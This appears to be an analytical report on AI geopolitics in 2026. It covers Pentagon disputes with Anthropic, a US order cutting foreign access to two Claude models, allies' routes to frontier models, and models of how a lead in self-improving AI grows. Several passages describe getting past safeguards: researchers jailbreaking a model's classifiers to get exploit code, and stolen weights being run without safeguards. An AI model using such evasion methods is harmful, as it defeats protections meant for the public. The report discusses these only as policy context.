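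Two courts reached different results on the Pentagon's designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk because the designations relied on different laws. In August, a federal court in California set aside one designation because the law used for it covers sabotage or subversion by an adversary, and Anthropic was only enforcing limits on the use of its product. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The law used for that designation covers anyone who might "manipulate" how a product works, and the majority held that training a model to refuse certain tasks counts, whatever the company's motive. The ruling does not bar Anthropic from working with the rest of the federal government, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), and the company was considering a further appeal.

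The Pentagon won the right to stop using Claude but did not get a version without the restrictions. The ruling still gives it leverage, because any company that trains limits into a model now risks losing defence business, and other AI companies were willing to take the work. The government has stronger powers over hardware. The Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to put government orders first, which could in principle include orders for computing time. It is much less clear that the act could force a company to retrain a model.

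The Chinese government can probably direct a larger share of its country's compute than the US government can. Segal describes China's policy of military-civil fusion, which speeds the transfer of technologies such as AI from companies to the armed forces. But the US government would need only about 14 percent of the compute in the United States to match all the compute in China.

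## Which states can use the best models

Chips are of little use to a government that has no good model to run on them. American companies build nearly all the strongest models, and Chinese companies build the best open-weight ones. Other states have to get their models from abroad or make do with weaker ones. Dependence on foreign models was already a familiar worry, and it became a practical problem in June 2026, when the US government cut off foreign access to two American models.

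### Routes for states that do not build frontier models

Renting is the easiest way for a state to use the best models. A ministry or company sends its requests to a foreign firm's data centre and pays by the token, so it gets the newest public models and needs almost no equipment. Britain relies heavily on renting. *UK Deepens Dependence on US Tech with New OpenAI Partnership* (Kirkwood, 2025) describes a July 2025 memorandum under which OpenAI would help spread AI through public services, including justice, defence and education. The memorandum is voluntary, so it gives Britain no right to the models if the US government objects.

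A state can also persuade the foreign firm to run its models in data centres on the state's territory. This keeps sensitive data in the country but gives little protection against a political cut-off, because the firm must still obey its own government. The June order covered foreign nationals anywhere, so a British user would have lost access whether the server was in Virginia or Manchester.

Nobody can take back an open-weight model that a state has already downloaded, but the state still has to pay for the chips, electricity and engineers to run it. Britain's AI hardware plan is worth £1.1 billion, or about $1.4 billion. If Britain spent all of it on chips at $40,000 each, it could buy 35,000. With the round numbers from the earlier worked example, those chips would run about 175,000 agents at once, compared with five million for the United States. The real number would be lower, because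 part of the money would go to buildings and power.

Several states could share the cost of building a model, as European countries did to build Airbus aircraft. They would control the model, but would have to agree on where to build the data centres and who gets priority in a crisis.

A state that controls something AI companies need can trade it for access to the best models. The Netherlands could do this with ASML's lithography machines, for example. A state loses little by threatening to withhold supplies if the threat works, but it loses a great deal if it has to follow through.

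| Route | Capability | Cost | What a foreign government could cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent from a foreign firm | Newest public models | Pay by the token | Everything, within hours |
| Host a foreign firm's models at home | Newest public models, perhaps after a delay | Long contracts, land and electricity | The right to use the models, and all updates |
| Run open-weight models | About three months behind overall, more in cyber | Chips, electricity and engineers | New chips and later versions, but not existing copies |
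| Build a model with other states | Probably well behind at first | Billions of dollars, shared | New chips |
| Trade on a chokepoint | Whatever the bargain secures | Lost sales and retaliation if the threat fails | Access, if it is willing to lose the supplies |

A state can combine these routes by renting the newest models and keeping an open-weight model and some chips in reserve. If it is cut off, it loses only the time needed to switch and the difference in quality between the rented models and the reserve. The reserve works only if staff have already tested it on their own systems. A ministry that has built its procedures around one foreign model may need months to switch.

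### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5, the public version, has strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity. About 150 organisations in sectors such as energy, water and health, across more than fifteen countries, had access to Mythos 5, according to Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème*. *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models* (Rieger, 2026) notes that the Canadian government had gained access to Mythos only that month.

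Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The US government learned of their report and responded with an export control order, which reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June.

The order barred every foreign national from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) says that the letter cited national security without giving specific details. *What Trump's Anthropic AI ban means for Britain* (Key, 2026) reports that the company had 90 minutes to respond. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.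 Its older models stayed available.

The government eased the order in two stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations. A source quoted in Reuters' *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026) put the number at more than 100, including many Fortune 500 companies. The same day, OpenAI said it was delaying the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and limiting the model to vetted partners, whose details it had shared with the authorities. On 30 June the government lifted the controls, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Foreign users of Mythos 5 had to wait longer, because Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over access for its international partners.

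Anthropic made concessions to get the controls lifted. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Users everywhere got a slightly less useful model because of a concern in Washington. The company also promised the US government earlier access to important new models, along with staff and computing power for joint testing.

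The security case for the order looks weak. When Anthropic repeated the work in Amazon's report, several less capable models found the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese open-weight model. Every model Anthropic tested could write the same exploit. Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but if it is right, the order kept Fable 5 from hospitals and banks in allied countries without denying China the ability that had caused the alarm.

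The order did little practical damage because Fable 5 had been out for only three days and few organisations could have come to depend on it. A similar order would do far more harm if the model had been running a country's tax office or hospital bookings for a year. The order also hurt American customers, which might deter Washington from repeating it. According to Fakti.bg's *UK Urgently Assesses Economic Impact of Potential Loss of Access*, Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, found this somewhat encouraging but warned that the United States could use access to AI as leverage.

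That deterrent disappears once companies can tell foreigners from Americans. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. Releasing a model only to vetted partners, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6, is an even simpler solution because the company already knows who every user is.

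### How other governments reacted

Leaders of the G7, a group of large rich democracies, met in France from 15 to 17 June, three days after the order. President Emmanuel Macron called the order "strictly nationalist", according to AP's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026), and said France would increase funding for its own AI industry in case cooperation broke down. He also argued that nobody would buy American AI if they feared that Washington could shut it off at any moment. His argument is weak over several weeks, because customers who want the best model have few alternatives, but it is strong over several years.

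Leaders at the G7 summit discussed a "trusted partners" scheme, which would give chosen countries or companies access to advanced American models. Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* reports that Macron expected progress within weeks, but the leaders reached no agreement at the summit. Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi wanted unrestricted access for democracies. India is Anthropic's second-largest market, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Restores Access To Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), so being a large market for a company evidently does not protect a country from restrictions imposed by that company's government.

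Earlier in June, Canada had announced a plan to help middle powers (countries with some influence but far less than the United States or China) develop an alternative to the largest AI companies. Prime Minister Mark Carney said the order showed the need to "build out and diversify" (Chan, 2026, *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance*). At the summit, Canada also backed a proposal by the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind for an American-led alliance to set rules for AI (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*).

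The European Commission warned that emergency measures must not discriminate against partners. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technological sovereignty, called Europe "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" in Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026). She wanted the EU to move quickly to reduce its dependence on foreign technology. In Britain, a minister told the House of Lords that the government was already investing £1.6 billion in sovereign AI, made up of the hardware plan and £500 million for British AI companies, according to the Hansard debate record *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

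These governments mean somewhat different things by sovereignty. Carney means "unhindered access to AI", which a country could have without building anything. Thorsten Holz of the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy takes a similar view in The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*, arguing that a country is sovereign if it can keep using critical technology during a geopolitical conflict, even if it is not self-sufficient. Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin wants Europe to develop and operate its own models because American ones can disappear at any time, sometimes for opaque reasons.

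Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thinks Europe cannot build models that compete with Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The spending figures support his view. If twenty governments each spent as much as Britain's £1.6 billion (about $2.1 billion), their total of about $42 billion would be a little over 5 percent of what five American companies expected to spend on AI infrastructure and related investment in 2026 alone. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen says Europe also lacks large data centres and enough power generation, and that the French company Mistral has fallen far behind over the past two years.

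China's record is the best reason to think a coalition could still build a useful model. Chinese companies trail American ones by about half a year with roughly a sixteenth of the training compute, so a coalition would not need to match American spending. It would need Chinese levels of engineering talent, though, and a willingness to put most of the money into one or two developers, whereas European governments usually prefer to spread such money more widely.

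Röttger would rather secure access through contracts tied to investment in data centres, backed by credible threats over trade. But the trade measures would take time to do damage. The world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year, or roughly 10 percent a month. If a dispute stopped every new chip from reaching the United States, the chips already there would keep running, and the country would have only about a tenth less compute than expected after a month and about 45 percent less after six months. Withholding ASML's machines would take even longer to have an effect, because foundries could keep using the ones they have. A European country cut off from American models would feel the effect the same day, so it would need a reserve that could last until its own trade measures began to hurt the United States.

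### Britain's testers lose access, then regain it

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and gave it only to vetted American organisations. This excluded Britain's AISI, which has voluntary agreements with developers to test models before release. AISI had been one of the few organisations with access to both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before their launch, and Mythos 5.1 was the first Anthropic model it had missed, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

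British officials worried that AISI might lose access to the most advanced models altogether. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, summarising a *Financial Times* report, says some suspected that Anthropic had withheld its new model from Britain at Washington's request, but nobody had confirmed it. Anthropic said only that it was coordinating with the US government to widen access at home and abroad. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had the model. He added that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

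Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back their newest models from AISI until American authorities had tested them. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* links the request to the models the two companies launched on 22 September. A senior US official told Politico that this was the policy for every new frontier model. Mint reports that the White House wanted time to secure American systems before partners saw the models. AISI's earlier tests are consistent with this policy if American testers went first.

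On 12 October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI would again test leading models before release. He said the institute was already evaluating the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). Asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on others' technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit, *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*).

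The September exclusion affected far fewer people than the June order, but it is probably the more likely pattern for the future because it took nothing from American customers and needed no public order. Britain mainly lost knowledge. A government that cannot examine a model before release has less time to find out what attackers could do with it and to patch its own systems.

The episode also shows how much influence expertise can give a country. AISI is the best-funded government body that regularly tests such models, and American companies benefit from its findings. Britain regained access within about six weeks, after ministers lobbied for it. A country with nothing similar to offer might have waited longer, or never had access.

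### How models spread anyway

Other countries can also obtain advanced capabilities without the consent of the developer or its government. They can download open-weight models, train their own models on the outputs of better ones, or steal a better model's weights (its trained parameters).

Sebastian Raschka (2026), an AI researcher, estimated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models on 3 December. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was about six months behind. A three-month lag means roughly that closed models reached the same benchmark scores three months earlier. The comparison leaves out models like Mythos 5.1 that only vetted organisations can use, so it understates how far a foreign government may be behind the best-equipped American users.

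The gap is longer in cyber operations. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) puts the October gap at 6 to 7 months. AISI measured a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 and a smaller one afterwards.

Depending on open weights also has risks. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen warns that nobody should count on commercial companies to keep releasing them. The developer of a Chinese model may also have trained it to behave differently on certain subjects or in certain conditions, which is difficult to rule out by testing. Ergo would avoid that second risk but add about three months.

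In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model a large number of questions and trains a weaker model to produce similar answers. This is much cheaper than discovering how to get good answers independently. Ten million answers of 5,000 tokens each total 50 billion tokens, which would cost $1.25 million at an assumed price of $25 per million tokens. The supplier can look for suspicious patterns and close accounts, but ten million questions spread over 10,000 accounts is only 1,000 each, about what an ordinary programmer might send.

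A distilled model learns only from the stronger model's answers, so it tends to be weaker on tasks that the questions did not cover. Its developer also needs access to the stronger model, so limiting Mythos 5.1 to vetted organisations made it much harder to distil than Fable 5, which anyone could use. A government that restricts access to prevent distillation also shuts out any allies it has not vetted.

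Stealing a model's weights would give a rival the whole model with no lag. The weights of a trillion-parameter model, stored at one byte per parameter, take up one terabyte, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer in a little over two hours. The thief could also run the model without any of the safeguards that operate outside it. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, so someone who stole Fable 5's weights could run it without the classifiers and might end up with something close to Mythos 5.

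A state that stole a model would still need chips to run it, and to keep up it would have to steal each new version or learn to improve the model itself. Chinese-linked groups account for most of the state-sponsored intrusions into technology companies that CrowdStrike has attributed, so attempts to steal model weights seem likely. A state that succeeded would have good reason to keep the theft secret.

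### A short lag and a large gap

A country whose models are only months behind the best can still have far fewer agents than the leader, because copying a model takes very few resources but each agent needs its own share of a chip's time.

METR's figures for the best public models, a time horizon of up to 27 hours that doubles about every 3.6 months, give an idea of how much a lag costs in quality. If a country's models follow the same path some months later, their horizon is:

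27 hours ÷ 2^(lag in months ÷ 3.6)

| Lag | Time horizon of the country's models |
|---|---|
| None | 27 hours |
| 1 month | 22 hours |
| 3 months | 15 hours |
| 6.5 months | 8 hours |

In August the British government ordered an urgent assessment of what losing access to new American models would cost the economy, and one official feared that even a few weeks without them would hurt. By this estimate, a one-month delay to every release would shorten British users' horizons by about a sixth. That would matter to software companies competing with American ones, but few other businesses adopt a new model within a month.

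If China ran models three months behind American ones on one-seventh of the compute, its agents could do much of the same work. But if each agent used as many tokens as an American one, China could run only a seventh as many at once. The gap would be wider on the longest tasks, because Chinese agents would also fail more often. If China caught up completely in model quality, its agents would no longer fail more often, but the United States could still run seven times as many.

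For most other countries, the shortage of chips is a much bigger problem than the lag. Only 33 countries have data centres that can train or run AI, according to the Oxford study cited earlier. Governments in the rest can download Kimi K3.1 Pro as easily as France or Japan can, but they would have to rent foreign computers to run it on any scale. Foreign suppliers could then cut them off, which open weights were supposed to prevent. The November chip rules already make renting harder for Chinese companies.

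### RAND's scenarios

The RAND report by Pavel, Ke and colleagues, *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, describes eight possible futures. The outcome depends largely on whether AGI development is centralised under a few actors or many can build it. RAND's newsletter introducing the report, *How AI Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025), gives three examples, which Geopolitic.ro (2025) reproduces.

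| Scenario | Development of AGI | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The New '90s | Centralised | The United States gains power and others trail behind |
| Cold War 2 | Decentralised | American rivals gain, especially China |
| The Corked Bottle | Halted after a large-scale AI malfunction | Several actors stop developing AGI |

In the New '90s, a country without its own frontier model would depend on American goodwill for access, much as in June 2026. Cold War 2 might suit such a country better in one respect, because it could play two suppliers against each other. In the Corked Bottle, models would stop improving, so a country that could download or copy the best existing ones would eventually have models about as good as the leaders'. The number of chips each country had would then matter even more.

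An earlier RAND paper, *How Might AI Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations?* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2023), described four possibilities for who would control AI: American companies, the US government, Chinese organisations that surprise the world with a breakthrough, or an international consortium of governments and firms. It treated control by American companies and control by the US government as separate futures. In 2026 the two overlapped, because companies still paid for and built the models while the government decided for a time which foreigners could use them. The paper also judged that AI lacked the chokepoints that help governments restrict nuclear technology and that computing power was widely available, and both judgements have held up poorly.

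Late 2026 has features of both the centralised and the decentralised scenarios. China can now build good models, and anyone with the necessary hardware can run those released with open weights. That hardware is still concentrated in the United States.

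## Whether an early lead grows or fades

American companies' AI models are a few months ahead of Chinese ones, and the United States has about seven times as much computing power for AI as China. Some researchers expect such a lead to grow quickly once agents can do AI research, because the leader's agents would build better agents, which would do better research. Others expect rivals to catch up by imitation, as they have with earlier technologies. Who is right depends on how strong a few feedback loops are.

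### Two views of an early lead

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let one actor achieve "complete world domination". A lead of a few months falls far short of that today, but some worry that automated research could make it much larger.

Suppose two countries make AI progress at the same pace, one six months behind the other, and automating AI research quadruples that pace. By the time the follower automates its research, six months after the leader, the leader is ahead by two years of progress at the original pace, up from six months. The follower then speeds up too, and the gap stops growing.

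The gap keeps growing only if better AI makes research faster still. If each further year's worth of progress made research another 50 percent faster, the leader would be working at more than nine times the old pace when the follower reached four times that pace. Researchers call this self-reinforcing progress an intelligence explosion.

The case that imitation will erode an early lead rests mostly on history. Sytsma notes that Britain's lead in machinery and America's in semiconductors both shrank as rivals copied the technology and invested in it. AI seemed to follow this pattern in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek appeared to match leading American models at a fraction of the cost, despite American export controls. A follower can also move faster than the leader did, because it knows which methods work. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* argues that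 the United States is in a "diffusion marathon", in which countries compete over how widely they use AI, but is preparing for a sprint to build AGI first.

Sytsma thinks each side is partly right and proposes a different idea, the decisive economic advantage, which is a self-reinforcing lead that grows until no policy the follower tries can restore the balance. The initial size of the lead matters less than whether it is growing or shrinking. A decisive economic advantage does not by itself let the leader coerce anyone, and Sytsma leaves open how it would translate into military or political power.

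### The three gaps in RAND's model

Sytsma's model has two economies, a leader and a follower, and tracks three gaps between them. The technology gap is in how good their AI is, the deployment gap is in how widely they use it, and the hardware gap is in the chips, data centres and electricity they have to run it. Each gap is the natural logarithm of the leader's level divided by the follower's, so 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, 2 about seven times as much and 4.6 about a hundred times as much.

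Leaving out the leader's temporary head start, the gaps change each year as follows:

change in technology gap = self-feedback × technology gap + learning × deployment gap

change in deployment gap = uptake × technology gap − deployment decay × deployment gap − bottleneck penalty

change in hardware gap = reinvestment × income gap − hardware decay × hardware gap

| Term | What it represents | Range tested |
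|---|---|---|
| Self-feedback | Negative if rivals copy the technology, positive if better AI speeds up AI research | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| Learning | Experience from using AI widely makes the AI better | 0 to 1 |
| Uptake | Better AI spreads through the economy faster | 0 to 1 |
| Deployment decay | The follower adopts AI too, and the leader's economy runs out of new uses | 0.09 to 0.36 |
| Hardware decay | The follower builds its own capacity | 0.10 to 0.37 |
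| Reinvestment | Extra income pays for more chips and data centres | 0.003 to 0.1 |

The bottleneck penalty applies only when the leader's deployment gap is larger than its hardware gap, meaning it wants to run more AI than it has chips for. In that case, learning depends on the hardware gap, because a country gains experience only from AI it actually runs. The income gap follows from the production function described earlier and, if investors respond quickly, equals the technology gap plus the deployment gap.

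Sytsma based the range for deployment decay on the spread of smartphones, which took four years to go from 10 to 50 percent of people, and the range for hardware decay on how long chip factories and data centres take to build. Learning and uptake matter a great deal, but nobody has measured them for AGI, so their range of 0 to 1 is a guess, as Sytsma acknowledges.

### How a lead can grow without self-improving AI

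Suppose the technology gap shrinks by itself, so that self-feedback is negative. Call its size technology decay. If hardware is plentiful, the lead still grows whenever

learning × uptake > technology decay × deployment decay

Whether an early lead grows or fades depends on the loop in which use improves the AI and better AI brings more use, and on how fast the follower catches up in each area.

With both decay rates at 0.2 a year, each gap would halve in about three and a half years if nothing else affected it. The product of the two rates is 0.04, so the lead grows if learning and uptake are both 0.4 (a product of 0.16) and fades if both are 0.1 (a product of 0.01). In the table, the leader starts about 10 percent ahead in both technology and deployment, and investors are assumed to respond quickly.

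| Years | Leader's income ÷ follower's, feedbacks of 0.4 | Leader's income ÷ follower's, feedbacks of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 1.7 | 1.13 |
| 10 | 4.4 | 1.08 |
| 15 | 56 | 1.05 |
| 20 | 55,000 | 1.03 |

The last figure in the middle column is absurd because nothing in the model slows a gap's growth as it gets bigger. A follower far behind has more to copy, and Sytsma notes that if catch-up were faster at large gaps, the gap would become very large but would not grow without limit. The model is more useful for predicting whether a gap will grow or shrink than by how much.

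The example also assumes that the leader never runs short of chips, which is unlikely if it is deploying agents everywhere. When hardware is the limit, a different loop takes over. Income pays for data centres, data centres allow more use, use improves the AI, and better AI raises income. The lead then grows if

learning × reinvestment > technology decay × (hardware decay − reinvestment)

With decay rates of 0.2 and learning of 0.9, close to the top of the range, reinvestment has to be above about 0.036. Sytsma loosely ties reinvestment to the share of GDP that a country adds to its AI infrastructure each year, so the threshold is about 3.6 percent. The $764 billion that Goldman Sachs expected five American companies to spend in 2026 is about 2.5 percent of American GDP. That is close enough to the threshold to take the loop seriously, but if learning is 0.4, the threshold rises to about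 6.7 percent. A shortage of chips can slow the leader and still protect its lead, because the follower has less income to buy chips with.

### What 4,000 simulations found

Sytsma drew random values for the terms from these ranges and ran the model 4,000 times over 20 simulated years. The leader got a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and investors responded either quickly or slowly. On average, about 21 percent of runs converged. In another 28 percent, the gap met the model's test for growing, but it grew slowly, and the leader's income at the end averaged only about 1.3 times the follower's. In the remaining 51 percent, the leader became at least a hundred times richer than the follower.

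For the leader to become a hundred times richer than the follower in 20 years from an equal start, its economy would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster. Studies usually define "explosive" growth as at least 30 percent a year, so this is an extreme outcome, and it happened in half the runs.

A longer head start made extreme gaps more common but did not change whether leads tended to grow or fade. With fast investment, extending the head start from 3 to 24 months raised the share of outcomes with a hundredfold gap from 46 to 62 percent, while the share that converged stayed near 20 percent. Slow investment delayed the gaps but mostly did not prevent them.

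The technology was self-reinforcing in 96 percent of the hundredfold runs. Of the other 82, the hardware loop produced 80 and learning and uptake alone produced only 2, because a leader relying on learning and uptake alone usually runs out of chips and ends up in the hardware loop.

These shares depend heavily on the range Sytsma chose for self-feedback, which runs from −0.30 to 0.50 with every value equally likely. That range alone makes the technology self-reinforcing in about 62 percent of draws (0.50 ÷ 0.80). Any positive value, however small, makes the lead grow, because the other terms cannot offset it within their ranges. Splitting the 4,000 runs by whether self-feedback is positive gives a clearer picture.

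| Technology | Runs (approximate) | Runs with a hundredfold gap | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reinforcing | 2,500 | 1,942 | 78% |
| Not self-reinforcing | 1,500 | 82 | 5% |

More than half of the runs without self-reinforcing technology converged. If self-reinforcing technology has a 10 percent chance of occurring and the rest of the model is right, the chance of a hundredfold gap is about 13 percent. The simulations are good evidence that self-reinforcing technology would matter far more than the other feedback loops, but they provide almost no evidence of how likely it is.

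The upper limit of 0.50 is also open to question. Sytsma got it from a formula:

self-feedback = 1.4 × (research speed-up − 1) × share that matters × share that lasts

The figure of 1.4 is the current yearly growth rate of AI software efficiency, which doubles about every six months. The speed-up of four comes from work by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, who suggested a range of three to six. Sytsma assumed that half of software progress matters for the economy and that a quarter of the extra progress stays with the leader. These figures give 0.53, which he rounded down.

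The formula assumes that only the leader automates its research. A follower a few months behind would soon automate too, and the advantage would then stop growing or grow more slowly, as in the six-month example. Under the formula, a leader with automated research also pulls away by a steady amount each year. The model instead multiplies that amount by the existing gap, so a bigger gap grows faster. The two give the same rate only when the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's.

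The model also treats agents as perfect substitutes for people, which again makes the gap larger. If the elasticity of substitution were 0.5 instead, even unlimited agents would only double output, so a hundredfold gap would need technology that made people themselves far more productive or took over the rest of their jobs.

### Whether a follower can stop the gap growing

Sytsma also tested two policies the follower could use against the leader. In these runs, the follower adopts a policy once the leader's income is five times its own and keeps it for the rest of the 20 years. The first, "full-stack denial", restricts the leader's access to advanced computing and slows its construction of hardware. The second, "ecosystem containment", limits where the leader can sell its AI, for example through standards and procurement rules in third countries. The table gives the share of hundredfold gaps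 that each policy prevented.

| Follower's policy | Self-reinforcing technology | Other cases |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Medium denial | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Strong denial | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 19.3% |

When strong denial failed, it delayed the hundredfold gap by an average of 1.3 years if the technology was self-reinforcing and 6.9 years if it was not. Acting earlier helped, and strong denial worked against self-reinforcing technology about a quarter of the time when the follower began at the smallest gaps tested.

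The policies do poorly against self-reinforcing technology partly because they are mild. Even strong denial lowers a leader's self-feedback by only 0.06, for example from 0.30 to 0.24. A policy that cut it by 0.30 would do much better, but it is hard to say what that policy would be. The 92.8 percent figure comes from only about 80 runs.

In practice, a country with a fifth of the leader's income would have to control something that the leader needs and cannot make. The Netherlands has ASML's lithography machines, but most followers have nothing comparable. Sytsma's finding that early action works better than strong action is more useful, because a follower has more to bargain with while the gap is small. But a small gap looks the same whether it is about to grow or fade, so governments would have to watch the feedback loops themselves, for example by tracking how much of the leader's AI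 income goes into new data centres.

They would have some time. With self-reinforcing technology, the median hundredfold gap took about 10 years to open, though a few took only three. Without it, the median was about 14.5 years.

### Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

The most useful evidence would be a measurement of self-feedback, since so much depends on it. METR came closest in 2026, when it spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the company's benchmark scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds METR's very uncertain estimate that AI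 accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration. If so, AI contributed about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, which means AI alone would have made scores rise about 1.7 times as fast.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that publishing the details risked "handing out a road map for others to go faster." His concern is evidence that rivals could imitate the speed-up. If they could copy it from a written description, the leader would keep its advantage only as long as it kept the details secret.

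METR says the figure might be too high because the benchmark index covers tasks that are easy to check, where AI does best, and because progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would inflate the comparison. The figure might also be too low as a guide to the future, since agents may soon take over more of the research. METR saw no major obstacle to continued progress over the next 12 months but said it was not confident about that.

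Anthropic estimated in September that its Claude models led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. The company's own models did the rating, and people supervised the work. If Claude had done that 26 percent instantly and nothing else had changed, research would have been about 1.35 times as fast. Most of a 1.7-fold speed-up would have to come from AI helping people with the rest of the work, which fits what staff told METR.

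Employees with access to Anthropic's best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR considered these estimates very weak evidence. Even if they are roughly right, the company as a whole is moving only about twice as fast, because projects still wait for experiments to run, for computing time and for people to decide what to try next. The speed-up will keep growing only if agents take over those parts too. The rise from under 1 to 26 percent in six months suggests that they are taking over some of them.

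Replacing 4 with 1.7 in Sytsma's formula gives self-feedback of about 0.12. A technology gap would then double in a little under six years, again assuming that only the leader had the speed-up. Because the feedback is positive, the lead would grow in the model, but far more slowly than at the top of the range.

The result surprised specialists. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on METR's findings, notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that the models Anthropic had in July had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold for automated research. METR also judged that Anthropic's public report in August understated the acceleration, so a foreign government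 that relied on published reports would have underestimated it too.

### The sudden fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* provides a different kind of evidence, the loss of OpenAI's models on a fixed set of test data. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and recent models below 0.8. Roughly, a model with a loss of 0.99 gives the correct next token a probability of about 37 percent, and one with a loss of 0.76 gives it about 47 percent.

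Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the losses that OpenAI disclosed, leaving out an internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and then 7.1 times as fast, by about 0.156 a year. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects new abilities to appear when the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70. A model at 0.76 would reach the middle of that range in about five months at the recent pace, compared with more than three years at the old pace.

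The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports a footnote in which OpenAI attributes this mainly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only partly to automation. The company does not see it as AI improving itself. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) gives a similar but fuller explanation. According to gw, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Once it fixed the problem, two years of ordinary human research and a stock of unused computing capacity produced gains at the same time.

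The curve should flatten when the backlog runs out if gw is right, but stay steep or get steeper if AI is driving it. Data from a few more models would help settle the question. Pachocki thinks an avalanche of AI-driven advances in pretraining is possible as soon as 2027. For now, METR's work at Anthropic is better evidence of self-improvement because METR investigated the cause as well as the trend.

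Neither set of data shows that the gap between countries is growing. Chinese models have stayed within months of American ones while American progress has sped up. But the gap in ability can widen even if the lag in months stays the same. If other American companies have doubled their pace as Anthropic has, a six-month lag now covers as much progress as a twelve-month lag did two years ago.

### When research might be fully automated

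Forecasters at the AI Futures Project think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). They define this milestone as the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than do without AI, even if those researchers were the best in the world. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

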